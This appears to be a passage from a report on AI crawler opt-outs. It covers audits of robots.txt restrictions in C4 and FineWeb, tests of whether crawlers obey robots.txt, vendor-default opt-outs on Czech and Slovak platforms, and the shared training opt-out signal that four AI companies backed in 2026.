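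Rankings of popular websites differ widely, so two counts of the "top thousand" can disagree. Longpre and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by the company Originality.ai, in which almost 35% of the world's top 1,000 websites blocked GPTBot. A lower figure in a later count doesn't mean that a tenth of these sites stopped blocking it.

### Whether the data commons is in decline

Crawler bans do not remove pages already in training datasets, so developers can still train on them. Roose, covering the audit for the *New York Times* in *Data that powers artificial intelligence is disappearing a rapid pace*, said that the data was "drying up", but C4 still contains text collected in 2019 from sites that banned crawlers in 2024. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, and found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that by August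 2025 prohibited CCBot from fetching those same pages.

A developer can also apply new opt-outs to data that has already been collected, which shrinks the supply of existing data it can use. According to *Apertus* (2025), the open language model's developers removed material from the FineWeb datasets if the source website had since opted out of popular AI crawlers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether new restrictions apply retroactively.

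Their definition of "restricted" also makes the commons look smaller than it was. Text counts as restricted if its site bans any one organisation, such as OpenAI, even if Common Crawl may still collect it and share it freely. In the head of C4, 28% of tokens were restricted, but only 13.3% came from domains that banned Common Crawl. More than half of the restricted text therefore remained open to Common Crawl, the source of all three datasets.

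The sample could also err in the other direction. Lawenda points out that lists derived from Common Crawl leave out sites that block its crawler, CCBot. Longpre and colleagues drew their domains from such datasets, so they missed sites that were already blocking CCBot at the time of the crawls. This error is probably small, because few sites blocked CCBot before 2023. The sample also excludes websites founded after the crawls, which may have added new open text.

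The audit measures what sites declare, and a declaration reduces a developer's supply of data only if its crawler obeys. Longpre and colleagues make their predictions conditional on crawlers obeying, and note that most automatic crawlers ignore terms of service. Researchers tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt in separate studies, mostly from 2025 onward.

The evidence indicates that permission to collect new text has declined, especially for news. This can change what models learn even if the total amount of text stays large. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets with a high rating for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with a low rating. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found, as Lawenda reports, that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Between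 the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of tokens from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Blocking may have contributed, but comparing two releases can't separate its effect from other changes in how Common Crawl collects pages.

There is less evidence that blocking has harmed model performance. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb text with a good score for educational quality had risen slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, though they had expected that quality might fall. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compares models trained with and without text from sites that opted out in robots.txt, and reports no significant loss of performance from leaving it out. The experiments used models small enough for a university budget, and the performance gap could widen as more sites opt out.

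### Researchers and archives

Blocking AI crawlers may first cut off people whom website owners never meant to exclude. Longpre and colleagues worry that owners who give up on listing AI crawlers will use an asterisk to ban every crawler, or will block Common Crawl and the Internet Archive to stop companies from taking data from those archives. Common Crawl reports that more than 10,000 research articles cite its archive, many on subjects other than AI. The audit relied on historical copies of sites from the Wayback Machine, some of which were incomplete because sites had restricted the archive's crawler. Longpre told 404 Media that when a site blocks crawlers, a large company can pay for a licence but most academics cannot.

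In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a comment on the audit, Open Future expects less harm to researchers in Europe because EU copyright law has a research exception. The exception helps research groups that can collect pages themselves, but groups that rely on Common Crawl still receive only what CCBot was allowed to fetch. The exception also does not help search engines or many web archives.

Longpre and colleagues would prefer that website owners state which uses they accept, rather than which crawlers they refuse. An owner might permit search but not AI training, or permit training only for models that are non-commercial or that credit their sources. In the simplest version, the illustrator would replace her growing list of company names with one statement that her drawings are not for training.

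## Tests of the signals and a shared training opt-out, 2025–2026

In early 2025, researchers at Duke University tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt and found that, on average, bots obeyed strict rules less than lenient ones. GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which collect training data for OpenAI and Anthropic, complied more than average. When robots.txt disallowed crawling of the whole test site, the two bots requested only robots.txt.

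Even when crawlers obey robots.txt, the file may not express the site owner's wishes, because platforms write it for many of their customers. Owners who write their own rules have to keep track of crawler names. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a shared training opt-out signal meant to spare them that work.

### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analysed about 3.9 million requests to 36 of their university's websites. For the main experiment they chose one busy site and changed its robots.txt every two weeks:

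- The original file closed only an error page, a test version of it and a secure folder.
- Version 1 also asked every bot to wait 30 seconds between requests.
- Version 2 left one folder, `/page-data/`, open to most bots and closed the rest of the site.
- Version 3 closed the whole site to most bots.

At the university's request, the researchers exempted eight bots, including Googlebot, from the bans in versions 2 and 3. The rules for all other bots used an asterisk as a wildcard, so the test did not depend on naming each crawler correctly.

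The researchers gave each bot a compliance ratio between 0 and 1. For version 1, this is the share of its pauses that lasted at least 30 seconds. For version 2, it is the share of its requests that went to the open folder or to robots.txt. For version 3, only requests for robots.txt count as compliant, so a bot that read the file twice and then fetched eight pages would score 0.2. The averages for each type give more weight to bots that made more requests:

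| Type of bot | 30-second wait | One folder open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data scrapers, which collect training data | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| AI assistants, which fetch pages for users | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| AI search crawlers | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Crawlers for search marketing | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Search engine crawlers | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Headless browsers, which run without a window | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
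| All types, including others not shown | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The bottom row supports the researchers' conclusion that compliance falls as rules become stricter. But many bots already paused for 30 seconds under the original file, so their high scores for version 1 don't show that they obeyed it.

AI data scrapers complied most when the whole site was closed. Their average score was 0.77, but individual scores ranged from 1.00 for GPTBot and ClaudeBot to 0.03 for ByteDance's Bytespider. When one folder was open, only 31% of GPTBot's requests complied, compared with all of ClaudeBot's. An owner who closes part of a site may therefore get less protection from GPTBot than one who closes all of it, although two weeks on a single site provide limited evidence.

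*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), in which Enze Liu and colleagues also surveyed artists, had found better compliance with robots.txt. According to Kim and colleagues, seven AI bots visited the test site. Six had promised to respect robots.txt and did so, while Bytespider had made no promise and ignored the file. The Duke results show the same pattern for GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Bytespider under a full ban.

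The studies' results seem to differ mainly because they counted different bots. Kim and colleagues' overall averages include headless browsers and general-purpose tools such as Python-requests, which anyone can use to write a scraper and which nobody has promised will respect robots.txt. Such a promise doesn't guarantee compliance either, since in the same study the search-marketing crawler BrightEdge scored 0 under the full ban, although its operator says it respects robots.txt.

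In the test of the full ban, 15 of the 47 bots did not request robots.txt. On three other university sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked the file at least once a week, so a new ban could take longer to reach them than the 24 hours recommended in the robots.txt standard.

*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites data from the company ScalePost on more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests there in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. This low share does not by itself show that the crawlers ignored the file, because a crawler that read it once and then fetched 666 permitted pages would have the same share.

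Bots that use another bot's name can make a crawler that follows a site's rules appear to break them. Kim and colleagues checked which network each request came from. If more than 90% of the requests under one name came from a single network, they treated the rest as probable impostors. They found such requests under 18 names, usually fewer than five per name. Googlebot had 33 out of 9,103. Impostors therefore explain few of the violations in this study, though the university's own filters had probably stopped others before they reached the logs. If the illustrator finds "GPTBot" in her server's logs after banning it, she should check which network the requests came from before blaming OpenAI.

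The perfect score for AI assistants rests largely on ChatGPT-User, so OpenAI's later warning about that bot may have put it out of date.

### Who sets the opt-out?

Lawenda examined who had written the opt-outs that crawlers are supposed to obey. The study covered the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains recorded by Common Crawl and reached 3,445,751 sites in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

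Lawenda traced each opt-out by comparing robots.txt files with the templates of platforms and hosting companies. An opt-out counted as a vendor default if the company adds it automatically unless the customer changes the setting. These defaults made up 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

The difference comes mostly from Shoptet, a platform for online shops, which added a training opt-out to its template in August or September 2026. If the illustrator sells prints of her heron through a Shoptet shop, the shop's robots.txt probably includes the opt-out even if she has never seen the setting. Without this template's opt-outs, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%.

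Few owners switch on an opt-out that is off by default:

| Vendor | Setting | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | on by default | 95% |
| Shoptet, in its three main markets | on by default | 60% to 67% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | owner must switch it on | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace | owner must switch it on | 0.2% |

The lowest rate for a setting that is on by default is almost 30 times the highest rate for one that owners must switch on. The defaults may not explain the whole gap, because these companies have different customers.

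A count of opt-outs is therefore a poor measure of how many creators object to training. A shopkeeper may agree with Shoptet's default, dislike it or not know about it. Lawenda notes that it is unsettled whether a vendor's default counts as the rightholder's own reservation under EU law.

Lists drawn from Common Crawl also miss many opt-outs. Slovakia's registry publishes all its domains, so Lawenda could compare the Slovak list with a random sample of 10,000 of them. In the sample, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the list. The list understated the Slovak rate by about a third because sites that block CCBot rarely get into Common Crawl's archive. Among reachable sites in the sample, 2.75% of those missing from the list blocked CCBot, compared with 0.35% of those on it. Opt-outs that did not name CCBot were about equally common in both groups.

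The missing sites also make platforms look more important than they are. Vendor defaults accounted for 30% of opt-outs in the random sample, while 47% came from files that appeared on only one site. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, but the other registries don't publish the lists needed for a similar check.

### How the shared training signal works

Owners who write their own rules often miss crawlers. In Lawenda's data, between 20% and 42% of the sites that ban AI crawlers by name ban only those of a single operator. The shared training signal would let these owners refuse training by every participating company at once. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that published the robots.txt standard. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*,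 reproduces the draft's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line has the form of a crawler name, but no crawler uses it. It tells participating companies that the rules below concern training. The rules work on paths exactly as they do elsewhere in robots.txt:

- For `/art/heron.png` only `Disallow: /` matches, so the owner refuses training on the drawing.
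- For `/press-kit/heron-small.png` both rules match. The Allow path is longer, so it prevails, and the owner states a preference in favour of training on that file.

This group doesn't restrict crawling. GPTBot could still fetch the heron illustration, and OpenAI would then have to leave it out of training. If the illustrator also wants to keep GPTBot from fetching it, she needs an ordinary rule for that crawler.

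Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that a group headed `User-agent: *` never counts as a shared training signal, even if it closes the whole site. This is sensible for old files, because an owner who opened her site to all crawlers in 2010 would otherwise now appear to favour AI training.

A robots.txt file without the new group contains no preference about training, so at first no existing file had one. Formally, that is neither consent nor refusal, but companies train without waiting for consent. Abu-Fadel reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, therefore objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless the owner opts out. The EU's rule on data mining has the same default.

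### What each company has promised

The four companies have announced different start dates, and an identical group in robots.txt will not have the same effect at each of them:

| Company | Start | What the shared opt-out will cover |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027, as it crawls pages | training only |
| Google | early 2027 | training of Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI |
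| OpenAI | "in the coming months", as of 30 October 2026 | training |
| Anthropic | no date given | training |

Reports disagree about whether Anthropic already honours the signal. Abu-Fadel wrote on 10 November that the company was rolling out support, while Sasson wrote that it had announced nothing as of 30 October. Kelley's message to an IETF mailing list that day, which Rijo quotes, is the closest to a statement from the company. Kelley wrote that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft", but did not say when it would finish. Anthropic had not said that it was obeying the signal.

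Until the companies finish the shared signal, site owners still need their existing rules. OpenAI's current crawler controls will continue to apply after that, according to its *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. Sasson notes that OpenAI has not said which rule would prevail if a site allowed GPTBot but refused training through the shared signal.

Google's version of the shared opt-out covers more than training. Schwartz (2026) quotes the company's plan in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. Google will treat the opt-out as a ban on Google-Extended unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended. That ban also blocks grounding, which means fetching pages to answer a question. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining grounding* that a grounded answer can point to the documents it is based on. The illustrator might welcome a link from Gemini to her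 page about drawing herons, even though she doesn't want Google to train on the drawing.

If a website owner who has blocked Google-Extended adds a rule that allows it, her page can appear in Gemini's answers again, but Google may also use it for training. She can't allow only one of these uses. Allowing or blocking Google-Extended doesn't affect AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI features in Google Search. Owners can opt out of those with a setting in Search Console, Google's service for website owners. Sites that opt out get no visitors from these features, according to a Google statement quoted by OSnews.

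Microsoft lets site owners control AI training and search grounding separately, according to *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026). An owner can refuse training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite the site. Another setting allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding services it sells to other businesses. Owners can also refuse grounding altogether, but their sites then appear less often in AI answers. None of these choices affects ordinary Bing rankings.

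According to Sasson, once Microsoft finds either new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore all the NoArchive and NoCache tags that the site's owner has been using to limit AI use. Grounding is allowed by default, so if the illustrator adds only the shared training opt-out, she could allow grounding on pages where her old tags had prevented it. She can avoid this by first setting the new grounding preference on those pages. Even on sites without the new preferences, the old tags will stop limiting AI use on 1 March 2027. Abu-Fadel mistakenly gives 1 February, the date Microsoft begins to honour the new preferences.

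### Content-Usage and Content Signals

The shared signal competes with two other proposals for stating how others may use a work. The IETF's AI Preferences working group has spent nearly two years on its own format. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Attachment*, give this example:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Here the Allow line lets crawlers fetch the site, and the last line refuses training. A server can also send the Content-Usage line as an HTTP header with a single file, so an illustrator could refuse training on just one drawing.

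Cloudflare introduced the other format, Content Signals, in 2025. Shoptet's default, `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`, uses this format. IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), a draft addressed to the working group, also covers search and training.

Content Signals can express more in one line, letting the owner accept search while refusing training. But Content-Signal and Content-Usage are new types of line, and Sasson notes that Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognise. The shared signal uses only line types that crawlers already read, which Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, considers its main advantage over the working group's format.

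The thousands of Shoptet shops that refuse training through Content Signals have therefore not opted out in the format that the four companies plan to share. Each owner would have to add the new group, unless Shoptet added it to the template. Changing the template would probably reach more shops than any appeal to their owners.

The shared signal also depends on how the working group defines AI training. Keller and Thomson (2026) warn in *AI Preference Vocabulary* that the text of their August draft does not reflect consensus. According to Cooper, the group has nearly settled what counts as training and has provisionally agreed on most of its definition of search. Its members are still arguing over grounding and other uses of content after training.

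### One rule for many companies

The companies' main argument for the shared signal, according to OpenAI, is that one rule can replace separate rules for every provider. A shared rule would have helped the site owners in "Consent in Crisis" who tried to refuse Anthropic under the wrong names. It would also cover a participating company's new crawlers without any change to the file.

The signal doesn't help with companies that haven't joined, such as Meta, though Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company supports publishers' ability to express preferences. The four companies could also still get opted-out material indirectly, because they have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl. For that reason, Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents publishers, called the signal "window dressing," though he still thought it worth having as one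 more control.

Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, points out that the proposal has no formal standing at the IETF. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. The working group had adopted its own two drafts as a basis for further work but had not yet considered Kelley's. Springer called the companies' decision to back the proposal before the IETF had finished its review "the antithesis" of the standards process. Cooper is less concerned about the order of events, because support from four of the largest AI providers could make the signal a standard in practice whatever the IETF decides.

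She finds it more significant that the signal has no equivalent for search. Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, could have offered owners a simple way to accept search and refuse AI training. The working group's provisional definition of search was available to them, as was its definition of training.

Cooper also argues that the industry has shifted its attention from training to how models use content afterwards, including for grounding. The illustrator can't refuse those uses through the shared signal, so she has to rely on each company's own controls.
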